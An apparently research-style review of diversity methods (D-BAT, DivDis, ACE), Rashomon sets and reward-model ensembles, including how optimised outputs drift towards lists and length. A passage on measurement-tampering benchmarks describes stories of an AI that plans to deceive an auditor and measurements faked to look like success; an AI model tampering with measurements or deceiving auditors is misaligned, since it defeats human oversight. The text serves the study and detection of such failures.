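Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining to measure how much the learner matters. They used Waterbirds with the perfect correlation between bird and background, and Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects. On Office-Home, the networks trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on real-world photographs.

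The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the combinations; the Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy. ResNet50 is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. "Supervised" pretraining used ImageNet's images and labels, while MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO used only the images.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
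|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

DivDis scored 21 points lower on Waterbirds with the second-best network than with the best. The supervised ViT was the best choice for both methods on Office-Home, but with DivDis on Waterbirds it did worse than ordinary training. ImageNet accuracy didn't predict success either, since the ViT with MAE pretraining was the most accurate of these networks on ImageNet but didn't come first in either test.

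The DivDis figures are for the head that scored best on the test, so a low figure means there was no good head to select, and collecting more labels would not have helped. The top figure of 70.5% is below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, perhaps because Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the dataset and turned off the random image alterations in DivDis's training.

Diversity still helped in some tests. On Waterbirds, with the supervised ResNet50, both methods more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. On Office-Home, most of the accuracy came from the network, and DivDis often reduced accuracy.

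### Adding more hypotheses

Training more hypotheses did not make up for a poorer network when Benoit and colleagues tested each method with its second-best one. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three, 49.6% with four and 48.4% with five, differences within the variation between runs. D-BAT's second hypothesis scored 57.1%, and its third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. Preliminary checks suggested that averaging the diversity penalty over so many pairs of heads made it hard to optimise.

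These results are evidence against adding hypotheses as an easy fix, but Waterbirds has only one prominent feature that competes with the intended one. In preference data, length, formatting, tone and confidence may all compete with the feature that people meant. Two hypotheses can't represent them all, and five might still miss the right one. In Lee and colleagues' grid of four images, going from two heads to four barely helped with the hardest feature.

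### When the unlabelled data don't suit the loss

For two concepts C₁ and C₂, the mix rate is the probability that they disagree on a target case:

r = P[ C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x) ], for x drawn from the target data

Benoit and colleagues report the "spurious ratio", which is 1 − r. At r = 0, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and at r = 1 the backgrounds are swapped. D-BAT's loss suits r = 1, while DivDis's suits r = 0.5, at least when the labels are balanced.

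In Proposition 1, they work out the consequences for points in a square. The correct rule labels a point by whether it lies left or right of centre, and the spurious rule by whether it lies above or below. The labelled points are all in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. Each classifier splits the square with a straight line through the centre, and the first hypothesis follows the spurious rule. To compare the losses fairly, they use a version of DivDis that trains hypotheses in sequence, as D-BAT does.

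| Mix rate | Second hypothesis from D-BAT | Second hypothesis from sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the two disputed quarters) | The correct rule | A diagonal line, right on half of the disputed points |
| 0.5 (all four quarters equally) | The reverse of the spurious rule | The correct rule |

DivDis misses the correct rule at a mix rate of 1 because that rule contradicts the first hypothesis on every target case, and the DivDis loss penalises the opposite of a hypothesis as heavily as a copy of it. The diagonal disagrees with the first hypothesis on half of the cases, as the loss requires.

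D-BAT's reversed rule gets every labelled point wrong, even though a hypothesis is supposed to fit the labelled data. The proof in the paper's appendix allows for this. It assumes completely confident predictions, so the logarithm in D-BAT's loss makes the penalty infinite if the second model agrees with the first on even one target case. Half of the target points lie in the same quarters as the labelled ones, so avoiding the penalty there means contradicting the labels. This argument is incomplete if the training loss is cross-entropy, which also becomes infinite for a confident wrong answer. If predictions are less than completely confident, both losses are finite and the outcome depends on α. In experiments with a large α, D-BAT did learn the reversed rule, and a small neural network used in place of the straight line also misclassified training data.

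A developer can catch D-BAT's failure by checking accuracy on the labelled data. The diagonal is harder to notice because it fits every label and disagrees with the first hypothesis exactly as often as intended.

The same pattern appeared when Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate in images that joined a digit to a vehicle or an item of clothing. D-BAT performed best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and performance fell by up to 30 points at other rates. Tuning α or adding hypotheses did not make up the loss. Daniels and colleagues found the same two optima across six datasets, so their method, ACE, requires disagreement on only some cases.

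The effect was much smaller on real photographs of faces, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. As the mix rate went from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8% and sequential DivDis's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Accuracy fell to about 74% only at a mix rate of 0, where the unlabelled data can't help. The 30-point drop came from artificial composites, so it may overstate the usual loss of accuracy.

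With preference data, nobody knows the mix rate of honesty and length in a large collection of unlabelled answers. Other pairs of features have their own mix rates, so a loss that suits one pair may be wrong for another.

### Swapping the better architecture

In a further experiment, Benoit and colleagues reversed the ranking of two architectures without changing any training labels. They compared an MLP, a simple network with no built-in treatment of neighbouring pixels, with ResNet18, a convolutional network. The correct labels again divided CIFAR-10's classes into two groups of five. For each architecture, they found a separate labelling that it learned more easily than the correct one. They then built a training set of about 12,000 images on which all three labellings agreed.

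Only the unlabelled images changed between the two versions of the experiment. The table gives the accuracy of D-BAT's second model.

| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's easy labelling is always wrong; ResNet18's is wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's easy labelling is always wrong; the MLP's is wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The first D-BAT model learns whatever labelling is easy for its architecture. Contradicting that labelling gives the correct labels if it is wrong on every unlabelled image, but if it is wrong on only half of them, the new labelling is also wrong on half. Replacing the MLP with a vision transformer produced the same reversal, although ResNet18's lead on its favourable data shrank to 11 points.

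The data were designed to cause this reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would happen by accident. It does show that the network and the unlabelled data need to be chosen together. A team that has checked what its reward hypotheses disagree about would need to check again after changing the underlying language model, even if it kept the same human comparisons.

### Searching among equally accurate models

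Other researchers study this problem through the Rashomon set, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as all models of a given class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. For some simple classes, a computer can list the whole set. *REALITrees* (2026) does this with decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, and uses the trees as a committee to choose which cases to label. It therefore doesn't rely on random resampling to find the relevant alternatives. The committee is still limited to rules that a small tree can express in the features it receives, so the bias now comes from the choice of model class instead of the training procedure.

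For neural networks, researchers cannot make a complete list and have to search for examples. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists several methods, such as perturbing the weights, randomly switching off units and changing the random seed. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find settings that preserve accuracy but change predictions. On three image datasets, this gave about as much diversity as retraining, with less computation. However, according to a reviewer's summary in *DIVERSE reviews*, every measure of diversity compared the networks' final outputs. Such measures count disagreements without identifying the features behind them.

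Some evidence suggests that these disagreements follow a pattern. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compares which images different networks treat as similar, and reports that a small predictor can use the internal representation of just one network to estimate where the networks will disagree. This fits the finding that learners don't produce arbitrary hypotheses. But a predictable disagreement can still be about a nuisance feature, such as an image's background or an answer's length.

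Concept bottleneck models make it easier to see what models disagree about. They first predict concepts that people have named, such as an animal's physical traits, and then use only those concepts to predict the label. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found five comparably accurate models that all recognised beavers but relied on different mixtures of physical, behavioural and contextual traits. A method that looks only for conflicting predictions would have treated the five as identical on those images. However, someone must name the relevant concepts before training, and for a reward model these would have to include the values that the hypotheses might disagree about.

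## ACE: asking for disagreement on only some cases

Suppose that 100 unlabelled photographs show cows and camels in equal numbers, and that animal and background conflict in only ten. A hypothesis that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background should disagree on those ten. But D-BAT's loss rewards disagreement on all 100, and DivDis's loss rewards disagreement on about 50. Both methods therefore push their hypotheses to disagree on photographs where animal and background match, which Daniels and colleagues call artificial disagreement. Their method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), requires disagreement on only a share of the cases, and the developer sets the size of that share.

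Several of the people who tested ACE have a commercial interest in it. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the paper's authors, co-founded Aligned AI, which develops ACE and partly funded the work. Gorman said that a patent was pending (Kahn, 2023, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*).

### How the two heads separate

ACE trains two heads on a shared network, and both must fit the labelled data. For each batch of unlabelled cases, it then does the following:

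1. It calculates how likely each case is to receive the answers "cow" from head 1 and "camel" from head 2, and how likely it is to receive the reverse.
2. It ranks the cases by each probability and keeps only the top few. The number kept is the batch size multiplied by a lower bound on how often that combination occurs.
3. It treats the combination as the correct pair of labels for the cases it kept, and trains both heads towards it. The diversity objective ignores the other cases.

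For a case kept as "cow, camel", the penalty is

−log p₁(cow|x) − log p₂(camel|x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities. Suppose head 1 gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a cow and head 2 gives it 40%. The probability of "cow, camel" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If this puts the photograph near the top of the ranking, the penalty is 0.87, and it falls to 0.10 once each head is 95% confident of its own answer. A photograph that both heads confidently call a cow has a probability of only about 0.05. It normally stays out of the selection, so nothing pushes the heads apart on it.

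This is a form of self-training, in which a model's own predictions become its training labels. Self-training can reinforce early mistakes, and here it also amplifies whatever small difference between the heads appears first. ACE therefore raises the required share gradually from zero, so training starts with the few cases where the heads differ most.

The developer also has to decide whether to set a separate quota for each direction of disagreement. In the CelebA test with hair colour and gender, about 98% of the conflicting images showed dark-haired women and 2% showed blond men. Equal quotas would have made the heads treat other images as conflicts of the rarer kind. Daniels and colleagues used separate quotas for balanced datasets and a combined one for unbalanced datasets, and found that the choice substantially affected the results.

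### Would the heads find human concepts?

Daniels and colleagues expect ACE to favour human concepts partly because the correct pair of concepts minimises its loss. If enough cases conflict in each direction to meet the bound, the correct pair can fill every quota with real conflicts and incur no penalty. If there are too few, some of the selected cases must get a wrong label.

The losses of D-BAT and DivDis each suit the correct pair at only one mix rate. With unbalanced labels, the rate for DivDis is no longer 0.5 but

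r* = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of target cases to which the two concepts give the same chosen label, such as "cow". In the CelebA data it was 0.75 when 75% of the images were conflicting.

The guarantee is limited because other pairs of heads can also incur no penalty. Daniels and colleagues point out that the correct concepts also minimise the ordinary training loss, since they fit the labelled data perfectly, and that a loss with this property can have other minima arbitrarily far from the right answer. For example, the head that reverses its answers in dim photographs, paired with an ordinary animal classifier, satisfies any bound up to 0.5 if half the unlabelled photographs are dim. The paper lists as a fundamental limitation that heads can disagree because of unrelated features as long as both fit the labelled data.

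The bound can't correct this, and a high bound may make it worse. Suppose that honesty, length and formatting all predict people's choices in the labelled data. In the unlabelled data, honesty conflicts with length in 5% of pairs of answers, while length conflicts with formatting in 50%. With a bound of 5%, both pairs of hypotheses can reach a penalty of zero, so the loss doesn't favour either. With a bound of 50%, only the length and formatting pair can. Raising the bound therefore favours features that conflict often, whether or not people care about them.

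Daniels and colleagues also expect the heads to train stably together, whereas D-BAT's second model has to build on whatever mixture of features the first has learned. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, D-BAT classified birds with 60.2% accuracy. This rose to 89.6% when the researchers supplied correct background labels for the other model, probably because a model with a clean concept of the background gives the bird model something more useful to disagree with. The result supports the criticism of D-BAT, but it doesn't show that joint training always finds clean concepts.

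The remaining reason is that self-training tends to place the boundary between two labels where there are few cases. A boundary through a dense region leaves the model uncertain about the many cases close to it, and the loss penalises uncertainty. If human concepts correspond to natural clusters, with few cases in between, ACE should tend to find them. The head that reverses its answers in dim photographs would be harder to learn if brightness varied smoothly, because its boundary would run through a dense region. This would not apply if the photographs fell into separate bright and dim groups.

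Some of the tests had such clusters built in. Lee and colleagues scattered the points in their two-dimensional problem evenly across a square. Daniels and colleagues moved them into four tight groups, one in the middle of each quarter of the square, to resemble features with only two possible values. Handwritten zeros and ones also form clear groups.

It is much less obvious that this assumption favours values in written answers, and it could easily favour formatting over honesty. An answer either has a bulleted list or doesn't, while honesty often comes in degrees, from a plain falsehood to a slightly misleading emphasis. Length also varies smoothly over a large collection, but it could form clusters if, say, one source of answers was terse and another was wordy.

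Some indirect evidence comes from inside reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for examining them and applies it to two models, Skywork and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, it finds a direction in the model's representation and measures how closely this aligns with the direction that raises the reward. A value of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Skywork, the alignment was 0.323 for verbosity, 0.290 for helpfulness and 0.287 for formality. Moving the representation towards verbosity raised the reward slightly more than moving it the same distance towards helpfulness. In ArmoRM, none of the six alignments was above 0.08.

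So at least one reward model represents style about as accessibly as helpfulness, and the pattern differs between models. However, answers can be spread evenly along a direction, with no gap separating them into clusters. A proper test of ACE's assumption would need to check whether unlabelled answers leave a gap between honest and dishonest ones, and whether that gap is clearer than the gaps between styles.

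### Six datasets and five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on the toy problem, two sets of joined images, Waterbirds, CelebA and a text dataset. The text task was to recognise when one sentence contradicts another. In the labelled data, contradictions always contained negation words and other pairs never did. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and tested ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They counted both the intended and the spurious concept as valid, so a method had to recover both.

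ACE outperformed the other methods when its bound held and was reasonably close to the true mix rate. With a bound of 0.5 and a low mix rate, it did substantially worse if the required share did not start small and rise gradually. With that gradual increase, the same bound gave about the best worst-group accuracy across the range of mix rates on the three more realistic datasets, even though it was too high for some of those rates. The loss can therefore work in practice when the condition in the proof fails, perhaps because the heads learn the right concepts while the required share is still small.

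The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where the labelled data include some birds on the wrong background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

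With a bound of 0.1, ACE did much worse than DivDis on the worst group and barely better than ordinary training, though its results varied a lot between runs. With a bound of 0.5, it was only slightly better than DivDis at classifying birds, but its other head was much better at classifying backgrounds.

The second head matters if the heads' disagreements are used to choose questions for a person. If bird and background conflict in half the images and the heads' errors are independent, about 31% of the disagreements between the DivDis heads would fall on images where bird and background match, compared with about 15% for ACE with a bound of 0.5. An answer about one of those images reveals little about whether the label refers to the bird or the background. Worst-group accuracy, the usual way to score these methods, doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the better head.

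### Finding the right bound

Someone using ACE on new data won't know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with many bounds and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. If the bound is too high, the heads have to disagree where the concepts agree, and the loss should rise. This method worked very well for the joined images and moderately well for Waterbirds and CelebA. But they used the true mix rates and test results to choose the cut-off for a noticeable rise, and they call it somewhat ad hoc.

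The held-out loss was also useful for choosing a model, because it requires no labels for the target data and correlated almost perfectly with ACE's test accuracy. Fit to the labelled data alone would have been a poor guide, since models with a better fit tended to do worse on the target data. For DivDis and D-BAT, how well the full held-out loss predicted test accuracy depended on the mix rate.

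This is a practical advantage over methods that need target labels for tuning. It doesn't solve the problem of nuisance features, since a low loss shows only that the heads disagree confidently about something. In these experiments, the researchers already knew which two concepts to look for.

### Telling real outcomes from false measurements

Of these tests, the one closest to human oversight concerns measurements that make a bad outcome look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced datasets for studying this problem. One contains short programs in which a diamond may or may not remain in a vault, with several readings that are supposed to show whether it is there. Another contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit but may plan to deceive the auditor instead.

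Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always correct. Two hypotheses fit this part equally well: that the label records the real outcome, and that it records what the measurements indicate. They disagree in the untrusted part, where some measurements are false. This disagreement is value-relevant by design, because people want the diamond itself, not just measurements that indicate one.

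The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Daniels and colleagues' experiments, the best method, which learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another, scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE used the untrusted cases without their measurements, but came within 1% of the best score on the diamonds. On the stories, it fell short of the best method but clearly beat two simple baselines, one trained only on trusted cases and the other trained to predict the measurements. DivDis also beat the baselines, but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

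Two features of the setup helped ACE. Its bound of 0.1 matched the share of false successes, which was about 10%. The researchers also knew that a real success would almost never look like a failure, so they asked for disagreement in one direction only. They could then choose which head to keep without asking anyone, because the head that tracks the real outcome should answer "no" wherever the two disagree. If the two hypotheses were honesty and length, either answer could score higher under either hypothesis, so researchers could not use this rule.

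The data are also artificial. Roger and colleagues consider the diamond dataset their least realistic, and warn that a method may succeed on it by exploiting patterns that real cases lack. The trusted stories are deliberately written in a simpler style than the untrusted ones, so heads could disagree about how to treat complex stories rather than about whether the profit is real. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this risk. ACE's lead over the baselines suggests that its heads learned more than the difference in style, but style may still have had some influence.

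*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) still lists solutions to the wider problem of extending human values to new situations as an intended output of a proposed research programme.

### When the goal itself is in dispute

An earlier experiment applied ACE to rewards in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned exactly the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the ordinary agent ran past it and kept going right.

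ACE collected images from 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there and produced two candidate reward functions, one that corresponded to reaching the end and one to reaching the coin. The researchers propose showing a person one high-scoring image for each function and asking which is right. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
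|---|---|
| Moves right using simple random actions | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The answer added about six percentage points over averaging the two functions. In a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. Here, one answer resolved a disagreement between the hypotheses about what the agent should achieve.

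Some of the gain over the ordinary agent may have come from extra training, since only the ACE agents trained on the new levels. The researchers had also deliberately changed only the coin's position, so the unlabelled images pointed to the right distinction. Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and did not explain how it worked, so the result may not apply to the algorithm published in 2025.

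The experiment does suggest a practical way to see what hypotheses disagree about. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, did something similar with photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. The two photographs that the classifiers disagreed about most were enough to show that one classifier used brightness and the other detected tanks. For language reward models, a developer could show a reader the answers that each hypothesis scores highest. If one hypothesis favours long answers and the other candid ones, the reader might well notice, but probably only after seeing several from each, because any two answers also differ in many other ways.

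## Reward model ensembles that agree on length and lists

If we ask a person only about cases where reward hypotheses disagree, we never ask about a nuisance feature that every hypothesis rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such features when they trained language models against ensembles of reward models. They used no diversity objective, so the study shows what ordinary variation between training runs can and can't reveal.

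### Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs

The researchers pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Each run had its own seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. For two tasks, judging summaries of Reddit posts and judging replies from a helpful assistant, the models learned from human comparisons. For the third, judging whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with it, the models learned from labelled examples of logical entailment.

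The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant replies and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points. But they disagreed when picking the best of several new outputs. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked different Reddit summaries.

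| Candidates | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 22% | 50% |
| 16 | 43% | 60% | 94% |
| 64 | 57% | 74% | 98% |

With 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed 55% to 61% of the time, depending on size and on whether they judged summaries or replies. Two models from the same run disagreed roughly 30% to 45% of the time.

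These figures overstate how much the models differed, because several of the 64 candidates may be almost equally good. The scores are more informative. On the largest models' own scale, the average summary scored 0.67 before any selection. When one of these models picked the best of 64, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63, and models from different runs scored them 2.35. Models from the same run therefore reproduced about 89% of the apparent gain, and models from different runs about 76%. The rest of the gain depends on the seed, and the reproduced part includes any error that all the models share as well as real improvement.

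The reward models' rankings of new summaries became less correlated as reinforcement learning went on, especially when only a weak penalty kept the language model close to its starting point.

Averaging the scores of five reward models gave better results than using one. The next table shows how often an output picked by the largest reward models beat one from the unoptimised language model, as judged by a bigger T5 reward model.

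| Reward used to pick the output | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The extra disagreement between pretraining runs was therefore useful for cancelling errors, but less useful as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average, which penalises outputs that the models disagree about. For the largest models with different pretraining seeds, this gave a win rate of 89.5% on summaries, slightly below that of the plain average. For the smallest, it raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

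### What every model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the optimised outputs with the answers in the preference data. About 8% of the assistant replies in the data were lists, compared with about 50% after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out more of the numbers.

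The ensemble gave no warning because its members rewarded the same changes. Language models trained against individual members changed in the same directions as the one trained against the average. Eisenstein and colleagues report the 50% figure for only three of the five members, so the other two may have valued lists differently, but training against the average still brought the language model to about 50%.

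Reward hypotheses that differ only over length produce useless questions. The reward models in these ensembles all scored longer responses higher, so they would have produced no questions about length.

The lists would have been hard to predict from the preference data. They made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, so a search for features that predict people's choices would not have flagged them. Perhaps lists tend to look organised or complete, and the models learned to reward that. Length was somewhat easier to predict because people preferred slightly longer summaries, but the optimised summaries were far longer than that preference could justify.

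Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move outputs into regions where all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

A simple invented example shows why even a growing spread of scores may not help. Suppose each reward model adds b points per unit of length, and that b has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across the ensemble. If one answer is Δℓ units longer than another and otherwise equal, then

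average lead of the longer answer = 0.5 · Δℓ
standard deviation of the lead = 0.1 · Δℓ
average minus standard deviation = 0.4 · Δℓ

The models' scores spread further apart as an answer gets longer, but the undeserved reward grows in proportion, so subtracting the standard deviation still leaves the longer answer ahead at any length. The penalty would remove the incentive to write longer answers only if the standard deviation of the models' length weights exceeded their mean. A rule that refers a comparison to a person when the models favor different answers wouldn't trigger either, since practically every model scores the longer answer higher.

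The models failed in a different way on the factual summaries. A vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so a high score may be correct if the model scores only consistency with the article. Readers also want details such as how many people were on trial or how much money went missing, but the training labels didn't record that preference, so all the models lacked it and training with different seeds could not have added it.

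### What the remaining disagreements were about

Eisenstein and colleagues counted disagreements and measured correlations between scores, but did not sort the disagreements by subject. The models' scores may have differed because of which details a summary kept, or because of phrasing that no reader would notice.

Two real replies illustrate the argument. In one case, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and averaging its score with the others reduced the error. In the other, all the models gave positive scores to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. The off-topic reply shows that at least one disagreement concerned something people care about, but two examples chosen to make a point can't show how common such cases were.

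*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) goes a little further by breaking disagreement down by prompt type. Its ensemble has ten small scoring heads on one shared language model, with 20,480 trainable parameters between them. The heads disagreed about answers in RewardBench, which has separate categories for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The paper concludes that this reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise".

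The categories alone don't support that conclusion. A refusal of a dangerous request is often much shorter than an answer that complies, so two heads could disagree about a safety prompt because they weight length differently. Testing this would require comparing answers that differ in safety but match in length.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab split each reward model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u that is individual to each. Averaging shrinks only u, and disagreement measures only u, so an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. The table below applies their formulas to two invented ensembles of five models.

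| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average: Var(c) + Var(u)/5 | Expected disagreement: Var(u) · 4/5 | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| No shared error | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |

One ensemble has a quarter of the other's disagreement but more than five times its error variance, so someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong ensemble.

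The last column uses another of their formulas, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. It gives the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. In the first ensemble ρ is 0.8, so five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A hundred would be equivalent to only 1.25, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

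Optimisation makes the difference matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how much, on average, an ensemble overrates the response it picks from K candidates. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution and no constant offset for the prompt, the limit is √(2v · ln K), where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's average score. For the ensemble with mostly shared error, the limit rises from 2.4 points with 16 candidates to 3.0 with 64. For the other, it rises from 1.1 to 1.3. These are limits rather than predictions, but they show that a shared error has more chances to determine which response is picked when there are more candidates.

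If five reward models all give long answers an extra point, they may share a mistake, or long answers may deserve the point. The scores alone can't show which, because they can't identify c. Finding out requires other evidence about quality.

If a second judge provides the estimate of true quality, its random errors affect the estimated error of every reward model at once and look exactly like a shared error. If those random errors have a variance of 1, the ensemble with no shared error appears to have an error variance of 1.20, which is higher than the other ensemble's true error variance. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the reward models. Taking the covariance between the two resulting sets of estimated errors removes the judges' noise.

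The remedy fails if the judge shares the reward models' error. Suppose the judge also overrates long answers, so its error is c. Subtracting its score from a reward model's score then cancels c and leaves only u, so the ensemble with mostly shared error appears to have an error variance of 0.05 instead of 1.05.

Eisenstein and colleagues may have had a similar problem, because the larger T5 model that evaluated their outputs was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to choose the better of two outputs. Ensembles still beat single models in this evaluation, but further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse in more cases than the T5 evaluations had shown. On assistant replies, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when they were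 used to pick the best of 32.

Researchers found the lists and the longer summaries by reading outputs and then counting. A search pattern that matches lists doesn't share the reward models' errors. But someone had to notice the lists before writing the pattern, just as a developer has to suspect that length is the problem before removing its effect from a reward.

### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

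The same model helps explain why disagreement can be a poor guide to which comparisons people should label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving tested this way of choosing comparisons on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled. At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. It stopped at 4,096 labels.

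A reward model trained on the comparisons with the highest ensemble variance was not significantly more accurate than one trained on comparisons chosen at random. Choosing the comparisons about which the model was least confident didn't help either. Gleave and Irving suspect that this second rule favours comparisons on which people are split, where one more label adds little information. Ensemble variance should avoid that problem, because it is low when the models all predict a 50% split.

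To test whether the variance itself was the problem, they replaced the people with an "oracle", a reward model trained on all the human labels. They could then calculate exactly how far the ensemble's predictions were from the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, the variance accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. The correlations may also overstate how well variance predicts error, because a preference for long summaries that the oracle shared with the ensemble would not have counted as an error.

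Gleave and Irving attribute this to all the members coming from one pretrained language model. Each member had a new final layer and trained on its own resampled version of the data, but the rest of the starting weights were the same. Gleave and Irving conjecture that staying close to a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed but also makes the members too similar for their disagreement to be informative. They recommend pretraining several language models.

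Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment supports the first half of this explanation, since separate pretraining runs did produce more disagreement. They didn't use that disagreement to choose comparisons, so it remains unclear whether it would have led to better questions. Even the separately pretrained reward models still shared a preference for lists and length. Gleave and Irving studied only summaries, and they note that random selection may be unusually hard to beat on such a narrow task.

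Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the effect of a shared history more precisely. They trained small language models that split from a common parent at different points and then saw the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted curve, models that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than fully separate models. Extrapolating the curve to models that share the first 90% gives a reduction of about 82%. Training only small add-on matrices after a late split reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

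These models predicted text instead of scoring answers, so the percentages may not carry over to reward models. The direction of the result is still discouraging for reward ensembles made of small heads on one frozen language model, because the members share almost all their parameters.

### Training reward models to differ

Fine-tuned reward models that are too similar can be trained to differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, using five reward models built by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a network's original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B and A. The A matrix determines which directions in the network's internal features affect the output of this added product.

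The diversity term stacks the members' A matrices and rewards a high value of

‖A‖* / ‖A‖F

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. The denominator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and about 1.41 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The term therefore favours members that use different directions.

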